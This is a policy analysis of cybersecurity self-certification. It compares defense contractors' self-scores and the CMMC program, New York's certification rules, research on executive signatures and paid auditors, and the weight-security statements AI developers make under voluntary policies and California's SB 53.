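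About 200,000 companies supply the department, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Since 2016, companies with federal contract information have had to meet 15 basic security requirements, and those with CUI have had to meet 110. The 110 come from Special Publication 800-171 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and cover matters such as passwords, audit logs, staff training and locks on doors.

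### How a contractor scores itself

Under the department's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and subtracts a set number for each requirement it doesn't meet. The deductions are largest for the failures that would help an attacker most.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Scanning systems for known weaknesses |
| 3 | 14 | Assessing risk periodically |
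| 1 | 51 | Locking the screen of an idle computer |
| No set number | 1 | A written system security plan, without which the company cannot complete a score |

A company that meets none of the requirements in the first three rows loses 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. Two of the five-point requirements allow partial credit. A company loses only three points if it encrypts CUI with a product that the government hasn't validated, or if it requires a second login step from administrators and remote users but not from everyone else.

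Suppose the radar company with 150 employees scores its unclassified network and finds five problems:

- nobody scans for known weaknesses (−5)
- staff can plug in any USB drive (−5)
- only administrators and remote users need a second login step (−3)
- idle screens don't lock (−1)
- the system allows unlimited password guesses (−1)

Its score is 110 − 15 = 95, which looks good even though an employee could still copy drawings onto a personal USB drive.

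An honest company can easily score itself too high. NIST's companion guide breaks the 110 requirements into 320 smaller points, and a company earns credit for a requirement only if it satisfies every point under it. An IT manager who sees a written policy on USB drives may give the company credit without trying to plug one in. If the manager also assumes that an outside firm still runs the scans when its contract has lapsed, the two mistakes together raise the score from 95 to 105.

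The company enters its result in the department's Supplier Performance Risk System. The department therefore has a score for each company that reports one, though the score's reliability depends on how well it was checked. DCSA, by contrast, receives no findings with a self-inspection certification.

### What happened when someone else checked

The Defense Department's Inspector General audited contractors' networks in 2019 and found that companies did not consistently implement the requirements for CUI. GAO cites this audit as the reason the department began its later verification program but gives no sample size, so the finding does not show how common the problem was. The audit also predates the rule on contractor assessments that took effect in November 2020. GAO's 2026 audit examined how well the department had planned the verification program and did not test the accuracy of companies'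 scores.

The best-documented comparisons come from settlements under the False Claims Act.

#### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, gave itself a score of 104 in 2021. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, an auditor it hired the following year scored it at −142 and found that it failed 78% of the requirements. By the auditor's count, MORSECORP had lost 252 of a possible 313 points, rather than the six implied by its own score.

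MORSECORP then left its score of 104 on file for almost a year. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, it submitted a new score of 57, from a third party, on June 15, 2023, three months after the Justice Department had served a subpoena about its cybersecurity. The commentary also noted no indication that anyone had compromised protected information.

The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* announced the MORSECORP settlement in March 2025. The whistleblower behind the case was Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

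Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. That is a sensible basis for liability, since MORSECORP knew the filed number was wrong. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid hiring an auditor, whose report could be used to prove what they knew. The Act also covers recklessness, which reduces the advantage of avoiding an audit, but recklessness is probably harder to prove than that a company ignored a report.

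#### LOGZONE

LOGZONE, a contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, with two Navy contracts, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. In 2024, assessors from the Defense Department's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, scored the company at −170, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

A company that loses 280 points has failed at least 76 of the 110 requirements, even if it failed all of the most heavily weighted ones. According to the Department of Justice, LOGZONE failed to implement required controls from May 2021, five months before it reported the perfect score, until March 2025. If true, this rules out another possible explanation for the drop, that the company earned 110 and then let its security decay over three years.

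LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that there was no whistleblower. The case went to the Justice Department as a direct result of the government's assessment, without which the company's self-reported score of 110 might still be on file.

| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
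| Score the company reported | 104 (2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Score an assessor gave | −142 (2022) | −170 (2024) |
| Difference | 246 points | 280 points |
| Assessor | Auditor the company hired | Government |
| How the case began | Whistleblower | Government assessment |
| Settlement | $4.6 million | $507,144 |

#### Other settlements

Whistleblowers brought several other cases. A defense contractor and the company that bought its cybersecurity and intelligence business settled for $8.4 million in May 2025, and the buyer was liable for the seller's conduct, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Mondaq reported that a former quality-control manager brought the case against Swiss Automation, which supplied parts to government contractors, and will receive $65,000, about 15% of the settlement. Honeywell settled for $2 million in 2026, but Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* stresses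 that the settlement resolved only allegations, with no determination of liability.

Companies occasionally report their own violations. In July 2025, Aero Turbine, a defense contractor in California, and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, agreed to pay $1.75 million over cybersecurity violations they had disclosed voluntarily.

These cases show that the reporting system can hold a score more than 240 points too high for at least two years without any automatic check catching it. They can't show what share of self-reported scores are wrong, because companies with accurate scores don't end up in settlements. The government could estimate the typical error by sending its assessors to a random sample of companies. With a sample of 300, it would know the share with badly inflated scores to within about six percentage points.

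These self-scores have led to far more visible enforcement than the NISPOM certification has. The simplest explanation is that a score is a specific claim about the company's security, and a contract clause requires the controls behind it. A prosecutor can compare a reported score of 110 with an actual score of −170, but the NISPOM certification contains no such number.

### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program

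The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in 2020 so that it would no longer have to take most contractors' word for their compliance. ("Certification" in the name covers both an outside assessor's certificate and a company's own statement.) Small businesses complained about the first version's complexity and cost. The department announced a simpler version with three levels in November 2021 and finished the rule for it in October 2024.

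| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses under the full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI outside the defense categories | 110 | The company, every three years |
| 2 | Defense-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside organization, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for critical programs or high-value assets | 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

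At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company meets the requirements. At Level 2, a self-assessment lapses if the official does not. A contract rule published in the Federal Register (2025) changed the official's title from "senior company official" to "affirming official" and made clear that subcontractors must submit affirmations too.

The CMMC affirming official states that the company complies with the requirements, whereas the senior management official of a cleared facility signs a certification that does not claim compliance. Undiscovered failures therefore make the CMMC affirmation false, although an honest mistake would not be fraud.

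The program is also stricter about unfinished repairs. Level 1 allows none. At Level 2, a company with some failures can get a conditional status if it scores at least 88 and finishes the repairs within 180 days, but it can generally postpone only one-point items. The radar company's score of 95 is high enough, but the company would still have to start scanning, control USB drives and extend the second login step to everyone before getting that status. It could postpone only the fixes for idle screens and password guesses. The NISPOM sets no such limits on open findings.

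#### Why the November 2026 phase did not start

The department planned to phase in the program over three years. The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessments. The second was due to begin on November 10, 2026, when many contracts would have started to require a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor.

The department suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, before it began, and set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days, as the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. Under the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, program managers may ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2, and they must remove requirements for outside or government certificates from open solicitations. Contracting officers must also remove these requirements from existing contracts.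 The later deadlines are on hold "until further notice," according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Contractors must still protect the information by meeting the 110 requirements, and they must still report cyber incidents. The department has also kept "select government-led assessments," but it did not specify in its announcement how many it will conduct. The number matters because a government assessment of this kind exposed LOGZONE.

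By September 9, two days before the 60 days ran out, the department was still working through more than 1,100 industry responses totaling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's problems. In late 2026 the department was again relying mostly on self-assessment, which it had created CMMC to replace.

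### The dispute over cost and assessors

Contractors' main objection is the price. The department estimated in its rule that about 76,000 businesses would need an outside assessment, at $104,670 to $117,768 each, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. That comes to $8 billion to $9 billion for each three-year cycle. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration puts the cost of certification much higher, at up to about $593,800 for a small firm.

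The two estimates may not cover the same costs. A firm with weak security has to buy equipment and advice before it can pass, which costs far more than the assessment alone. But contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2016. If a firm must spend $400,000 to meet them now, it should already have spent much of that money, so it is a little unfair to attribute the full amount to the outside assessment.

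Still, the incentives for honest scoring are poor. LOGZONE's settlement was smaller than the Small Business Administration's top estimate for getting certified. Most small firms would pay less than that for certification, and a settlement also brings legal fees and bad publicity. But a firm that thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught could rationally decide that falsely reporting a score of 110 would cost less than earning it.

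The second objection is that there aren't enough assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead an assessment, according to GAO. Spreading 76,000 assessments evenly over three years would mean about 25,300 a year, or 275 for each organization. Each lead assessor would have to finish 87 a year, roughly one every three working days. The phased start would have delayed the full load and given organizations time to hire, but the gap is still large. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts think the program needs thousands of assessors.

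Department officials first told GAO that they had not planned for a shortage of private assessors because they could not control the number of assessors, and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. In March 2026, GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if frequent, could defeat the program's purpose. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for external risks. Four months later, it largely adopted the contractors' argument. The memo suspending the second phase cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and severe shortages of assessors, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

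Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued that companies can have strong cybersecurity with less red tape. In September, Davies also said the program should be more dynamic and rely less on checks at a single point in time. That criticism is fair, because a company can pass in January and stop scanning in February, but it applies even more strongly to a self-assessment repeated only every three years.

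*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts.

Others think the department is making a mistake. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment organizations, told the department that contractors' self-assessment had already failed and that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification." The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but the MORSECORP and LOGZONE scores support at least its claim that self-assessment had failed.

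Surveys suggest that many companies weren't ready but are still preparing. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) cites a vendor's October 2025 survey in which only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for an outside audit. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports another survey, in which most respondents either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one after the pause. Redspin, which ran that survey, sells these assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certificates than the average contractor. If the result holds more widely, some companies must value the certificate for reasons other than the government's deadline, perhaps because larger contractors prefer suppliers that have one.

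### The software attestation form

Civilian and defense agencies tried a simpler form of self-attestation for the software they buy. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update to software that many agencies used. In September 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain from each software producer a statement that it followed secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the standard form in March 2024.

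The form had four main statements. The producer attested that it:

- built the software in a secure environment, with measures such as access controls and logging
- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy
- kept records of where the code and its components came from
- checked for vulnerabilities and had a way to receive reports of them

The chief executive or an employee with the authority to bind the company had to sign the form, which included a warning that a willfully false statement could be a crime. The producer also committed to telling affected agencies if any of the statements stopped being true, so agencies would learn of a problem sooner than they would from a yearly signature. A producer could submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead. If it couldn't attest to a practice, it could give the agency a plan to fix the gap.

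The Office of Management and Budget withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05. The office described the old process as unproven and burdensome, and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on risk, and may keep using the form.

The complaint that the process was unproven is partly fair. A "good-faith effort" to keep code trustworthy is nearly as hard to disprove as "full support" for a security program, and the form produced no score for an assessor to compare with a second score. But agencies could have tested the process by checking a sample of signed forms against the producers' own build records. The government dropped the signature requirement for software producers but kept it for defense contractors. Six months later it suspended the contractors' outside assessments, giving much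 the same reason as it had for dropping the signature.

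## What an executive's signature and an outside auditor add

Every cleared contractor must certify, so no comparison group exists to show whether signing makes contractors more careful. Other fields provide better evidence. Researchers have studied executives who sign company accounts, companies that promise to police their own pollution, and auditors whose clients pay them. New York's financial regulator has also fined companies that wrongly certified their cybersecurity.

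### How a signature could work

An executive's signature could improve security by making the signer ask questions, by establishing who is to blame for failures, or by making a false statement punishable. Each of these effects should leave different evidence.

| Possible effect | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| The signer asks questions | Companies find and fix more problems before signing, and leave fewer for inspectors, than similar companies with no signer |
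| The signer takes the blame | Executives who signed lose their jobs or pay after a failure more often than those who didn't |
| A false statement becomes punishable | Authorities impose penalties they could not have imposed without the signature, and later statements are more accurate |

These effects can conflict. Prosecutors usually have to prove that an executive knew a statement was false, so an executive who fears prosecution may prefer not to ask about the broken alarm.

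### Signed company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its quarterly and annual reports. The company must also maintain and regularly evaluate the controls that produce the information in those reports, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*. Section 404 requires companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. The Act also created a regulator to inspect audit firms.

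Because these changes came together, it is hard to know which of them improved the accounts. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) estimates that from 1987 until 2002, US companies increasingly used accounting judgments, such as how many customers would fail to pay, to improve their reported profits. This practice then declined significantly, but companies began to make more business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research spending. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that result from such decisions, so some of the improvement may have been a switch to methods that the signature doesn't cover. The scandals themselves may also have made executives and auditors more cautious.

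For a short time, executives had to sign without the new audits of controls. On June 27, 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top two executives of 947 large companies to swear that their latest reports were materially true and complete, or explain why they could not. Hirtle (2006) studied 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their share prices rose when their executives certified. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no share-price reaction across industries. At best, these studies show whether investors learned something from the signature, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

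Comparing companies with their auditors is a better way to judge whether signers ask enough questions. Bedard and Graham (2011) examined weaknesses in financial controls recorded during early Section 404 audits. Auditors had found about three-quarters of the weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. Companies also tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did. These companies' executives were already certifying under Section 302, so signing had not led managers to find most of the weaknesses that remained. The figure somewhat understates what companies found themselves, because it leaves out anything they found and fixed before the auditors arrived.

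Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied how often companies replaced their chief executives after announcing a restatement, a correction to accounts they had already published. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies exempt from Section 404 replaced them more often than before, while similar companies that had to comply replaced them less often. Executives in both groups had to sign under Section 302, so the signature alone can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a company that has been through the Section 404 process can cite it as proof that its controls are sound, and so has less need to dismiss anyone. If so, outside checks may weaken the personal accountability that the signature is supposed to create.

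Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first person to stand trial for falsely certifying accounts under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy argued that subordinates had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2005. Although he had signed the accounts, prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false.

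### New York's certification of compliance

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) avoids much of that difficulty because it can penalize a company for a wrong certification without proving that anyone lied. Since 2018, its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, has required the banks, insurers and other businesses it licenses to certify every year that they comply.

Under the original form, NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance*, the board or a senior officer certified that they had reviewed the necessary documents and that the statement about the company's program was true to the best of their knowledge. NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) replaced this with a choice between two documents, due each April 15. The company can certify, based on records sufficient to demonstrate it, that it "materially complied" with the regulation in the previous calendar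 year. Otherwise it must file an acknowledgment that it did not, which must identify every section it materially breached, describe how serious each breach was, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete.

| | Cleared contractor's certification | New York's certification |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | An inspection took place and management acted on it | The company materially complied for the whole year |
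| Alternative for a company that can't sign | None in the rule | A signed acknowledgment of noncompliance |
| Who signs | The senior management official | The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security |
| How long the company keeps the evidence | Until DCSA's next review | Five years |

The radar company's chief executive chose to tell DCSA about the three open findings, though the NISPOM did not require it. On a form like New York's, she would have to decide whether any of them was a material failure. If the faulty alarm was, she would have to name the rule it broke and give the January 15 repair date. Such disclosures would be routine, so DCSA would have less reason to see one as a sign of an unusually bad program.

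The regulation doesn't define "materially", so its meaning is open to argument. According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company can certify even if it has identified minor areas of possible noncompliance. This is sensible because few large companies comply perfectly for a whole year, but it also lets an optimistic executive classify an expensive problem as minor.

Requiring two signatures also helps because the head of information security usually knows more than the chief executive, and a subordinate who must sign has a personal reason to object to a false statement. The NISPOM's facility security officer does not have to sign anything comparable.

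#### EyeMed

EyeMed Vision Care, a licensed insurer, certified its compliance for each year from 2017 through 2020. In June 2020 an intruder had access for a week to an email account the company used to enroll customers. The account held customers' personal information going back six years. Nine employees shared its username and weak password, according to NYDFS's *In the Matter of EyeMed Vision Care LLC* (2022).

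Since March 2018, the regulation had required a second login step for access from outside the company. EyeMed did not start adding one to its new email system until March 2020 and finished that September. It had also never done a risk assessment that met the regulation's standard. EyeMed agreed to pay $4.5 million, and the order barred it from recovering the money from an insurer.

EyeMed filed the last of the four certifications on April 15, 2021, nine months after discovering the intrusion and six months after reporting it to NYDFS. By then EyeMed knew that the account had lacked a second login step for part of 2020, but it still certified compliance for that year. This certification is the most revealing of the four because, if having to sign ever makes an executive ask questions, it should have done so here.

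EyeMed maintained that it had made all four certifications in good faith. NYDFS nevertheless called them "improper" because the company had not complied, and Clifford Chance's *NYDFS fines health insurer EyeMed $4.5 million* (2022) interprets this as rejecting a good-faith defense. Good faith can still affect the size of a penalty. The 2023 amendment lists it among the factors NYDFS must consider, along with whether a violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate.

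The case also shows why it matters what the executive certifies. EyeMed had hired outside firms to audit its computer controls periodically, but none of their assessments covered the risks to the information in that email account. Because the New York form claimed compliance, that gap made EyeMed's certification false. A statement that a review had taken place would probably have been true in any year when one of those firms did an audit.

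#### Robinhood Crypto

NYDFS found EyeMed's failures after a break-in, but it found similar problems at Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading company, through an ordinary examination. The examination began in 2020 and uncovered "serious deficiencies," according to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*. According to Clifford Chance's *NYDFS flexes enforcement muscle in crypto markets* (2022), the company had too few cybersecurity staff, no plan for keeping the business running after a disaster, and an incident response plan that did not cover telling regulators. NYDFS therefore found the company's 2019 certification improper.

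Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million in 2022 and had to retain an independent consultant for 18 months, who would report to NYDFS. Robinhood's penalty can't be compared directly with EyeMed's because Robinhood's also covered failures to monitor transactions for money laundering and a second improper certification about that monitoring.

#### How much the false certification cost

Neither settlement set a separate penalty for the certification. EyeMed's single payment covered violations of seven parts of the regulation, and NYDFS could have fined the company for the other six even if no one had signed a certification. NYDFS also didn't name the executive who signed it in its findings. The case is therefore weak evidence that certifying adds much punishment or personal blame, though it is good evidence that NYDFS enforces the security rules.

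NYDFS has repeatedly faulted companies' certifications. National Securities, a licensed insurer, agreed to pay $3 million in April 2021 over charges that included falsely certifying compliance for 2018, according to Alston & Bird. Healthplex, an insurance business, paid $2 million in 2025 after improperly certifying compliance for several years, Pillsbury reported. NYDFS also required Healthplex to hire an outside auditor. But none of the three violations in the August 2026 settlement with Order Express, a money transmitter, concerned a certification, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026).

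Some indirect evidence suggests that these cases make companies more careful. After one settlement, Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* advised companies to document how they assess their programs and to spend enough time and money on this work. The rule should encourage this, but a law firm's advice doesn't show that its clients followed it. A better measure would be how many companies switched from certifying compliance to acknowledging noncompliance after each case, and whether NYDFS's examiners then found fewer undisclosed problems.

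### When companies keep promises to police themselves

A certification is partly a promise, since an executive who certifies management support also commits the company to future work. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep such promises. They used 1993–2003 data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance, and tested which of those facilities had improved their compliance.

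Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

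The finding about threats weakens the case for any scheme that relies on the signer's fear of punishment. An executive who signs to avoid punishment may do only enough to make the signature defensible. However, the facilities in the study had volunteered to police themselves, while cleared contractors and New York's licensees have no choice. The researchers also did not assign commitments at random, so facilities that committed under threat may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture.

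The finding about poor compliers is easier to apply. A signature may add little, because a careful company would probably inspect itself reasonably well without one and a careless company may sign without changing its practices. strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* describes a 2008 companion study by the same researchers, which similarly found that self-policing can help firms with good compliance records but is unlikely to help those with a history of violations. A regulator that used certifications to decide where it could inspect less would therefore do best to look at each company's record first.

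### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor could catch the careless companies, but may need their business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this conflict of interest matters in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

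The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and they randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system. It changed the audits in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each auditor to a plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and the auditors knew this would happen
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports

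The other plants kept the old system. To measure its accuracy, the researchers had engineers repeat measurements at those plants as well.

The old system was close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

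This is stronger evidence than any of the signature studies because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But those plants got all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show that independent payment alone would have worked. If the auditors had been paid from a central fund but nobody had repeated their measurements, some might have skipped the visit and invented the readings.

A later study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), supports the finding about payment. It analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before, and when the audit team had less experience or training. The study was not an experiment, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. Even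 so, the results suggest that a financially independent auditor can still miss many violations.

An outside security audit adds little if the auditor depends on the company and nobody checks the auditor's work. Not every auditor a company hires will lie. MORSECORP's auditor scored the company far lower than it had scored itself, but that auditor was reporting to the company, which had asked for the assessment. A Gujarat auditor who reported high emissions to the regulator could lose the client. Companies also pay the auditors who find weaknesses in their financial controls, but a regulator inspects those audit firms, which gives them a reason to be thorough.

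New York's rule requires independent audits only at its largest licensees. To qualify, a company must have at least $20 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates' revenue only from business in New York. Together with its affiliates everywhere, it must also have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. The auditor must be free to make decisions "not influenced by the covered entity being audited," its owners, managers or employees. But the auditor can be an employee of the company, and the rule doesn't stop the company from choosing, paying and replacing an outside one. The rule also bases the timing of audits on the company's own risk assessment.

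Accurate findings also need consequences. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports on another experiment in Gujarat by the four economists who ran the audit experiment. This one made the regulator more than twice as likely to inspect a random group of plants and to cite them for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the most extreme polluters or to impose costly penalties, and average emissions did not fall significantly.

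## What AI developers declare about their security

The largest AI developers publish statements about how they guard model weights, and California has required them to since January 2026. No law in force requires an executive to sign these statements, and government inspectors do not routinely visit to check them against the company's actual security.

A developer may describe its security in a voluntary safety policy, in a framework that state law requires, or in a report to European regulators that the public never sees in full. Regulators may be able to fine a company for breaking a promise in one of these documents but have no power to enforce the same promise in another.

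### RAND's five security levels

Several of these documents refer to a scale from RAND, a US research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible thieves into five groups by their skill, time and money. Each group has a matching security level, which a developer reaches if it could probably stop most of that group's attacks.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
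|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

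A level is therefore a prediction about who would fail to steal the weights. RAND listed security measures for each level, and an assessor could check those one by one. But no organization awards the levels, and developers have no equivalent of the 110-point score that defense contractors report, so two developers could both claim level 3 after taking quite different measures.

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would require help from the government's security agencies. Its estimates of attackers' budgets also date from 2024. AI can now do some of a hacker's work, so ten people with $1 million may achieve more than RAND assumed.

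### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind state

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. It includes a table with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. The distinction between plans and recommendations is very important for security and easy to miss.

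For example, one row covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4," meaning level 4. For its own such models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3. Anthropic has neither claimed to have reached level 4 nor promised to reach it, though a reader who finds "RAND SL4" in the policy could easily conclude otherwise.

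Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they aim to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic had revised the security standard earlier that month, and the revised version did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically target the company. A cleared contractor's insider threat program exists largely to catch sophisticated insiders.

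Anthropic's earlier policy promised more than its current one. It committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic now argues that a careful developer that pauses alone may only fall behind, leaving the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace.

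This argument is partly right about the security of model weights. If a rival has an equally capable model with poor security, a thief can steal that one instead, and Anthropic's extra protection prevents little harm. But if Anthropic's model is well ahead of the others, the thief has no comparable model to steal, so strong security would help whatever its rivals did.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also used RAND's scale. They recommended security generally aligned with level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The table paraphrases statements from both companies and marks what an outsider could check.

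| Statement | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | No, without access to its systems |
| Anthropic will publish updates on its protections in its Risk Reports | Yes, by reading the reports |
| Anthropic will log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats | No, though an outside reviewer with enough access could |
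| At least one disinterested outside expert will review reports on this work | Partly: the review may be public, but not everything the reviewer saw |
| Anthropic will complete ambitious research projects on security | Partly, if it publishes the results |
| Google DeepMind recommends level 2 or level 4 for certain models | Only that it makes the recommendation |

Most of the statements that an outsider can check are about publication rather than protection. Anthropic says its existing protections include "a number of noteworthy security controls," but the table in its policy does not list them. The "eyes on everything" logging plan is more specific and covers AI systems as well as employees, but it is in the table's row on models that can automate research. Anthropic describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as "not hard commitments."

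AI developers can reasonably be vague in public about their security, since a published list of every control would help an attacker find gaps. DCSA leaves self-inspection reports with the contractors for a similar reason, but its inspectors can eventually read them, whereas an AI company might never show its full security plan to anyone outside the company.

Anthropic recommends that once models can automate research, AI developers' internal controls should restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Such controls would address the problem in the Trenchant case, where the general manager oversaw an inquiry into his own thefts. The recommendation covers misuse of models as well as theft, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

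### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers." These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to securing unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties."

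That phrase covers thieves inside the company, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A company could comply with this item by accurately describing fairly weak practices. The law also does not define "unreleased." It could mean any weights that the company has not given to the public, including those of a chatbot that millions of people use, or only the weights of models that have not yet launched. The broader reading makes more sense, because a thief gains just as much from stealing a popular model as from stealing an unlaunched one.

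No officer has to sign the framework. The company may redact the published version where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require the company to send that text to any agency and sets up no inspections, so the attorney general would probably see the evidence only in an investigation or a lawsuit.

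SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer carries out its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive repeats the security team's assurance without asking for proof, the statement might be in good faith but not reasonable. The company, rather than the executive, is liable for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

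A company can also face that penalty for breaking its own framework, even if it never made a false statement. This is a strength, but it gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer publishes "we restrict access to weights" and another publishes "two people must approve every transfer of weights." If an engineer at each company moves the weights alone, the second company has clearly broken its framework, while the first can argue that it restricted access in other ways. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

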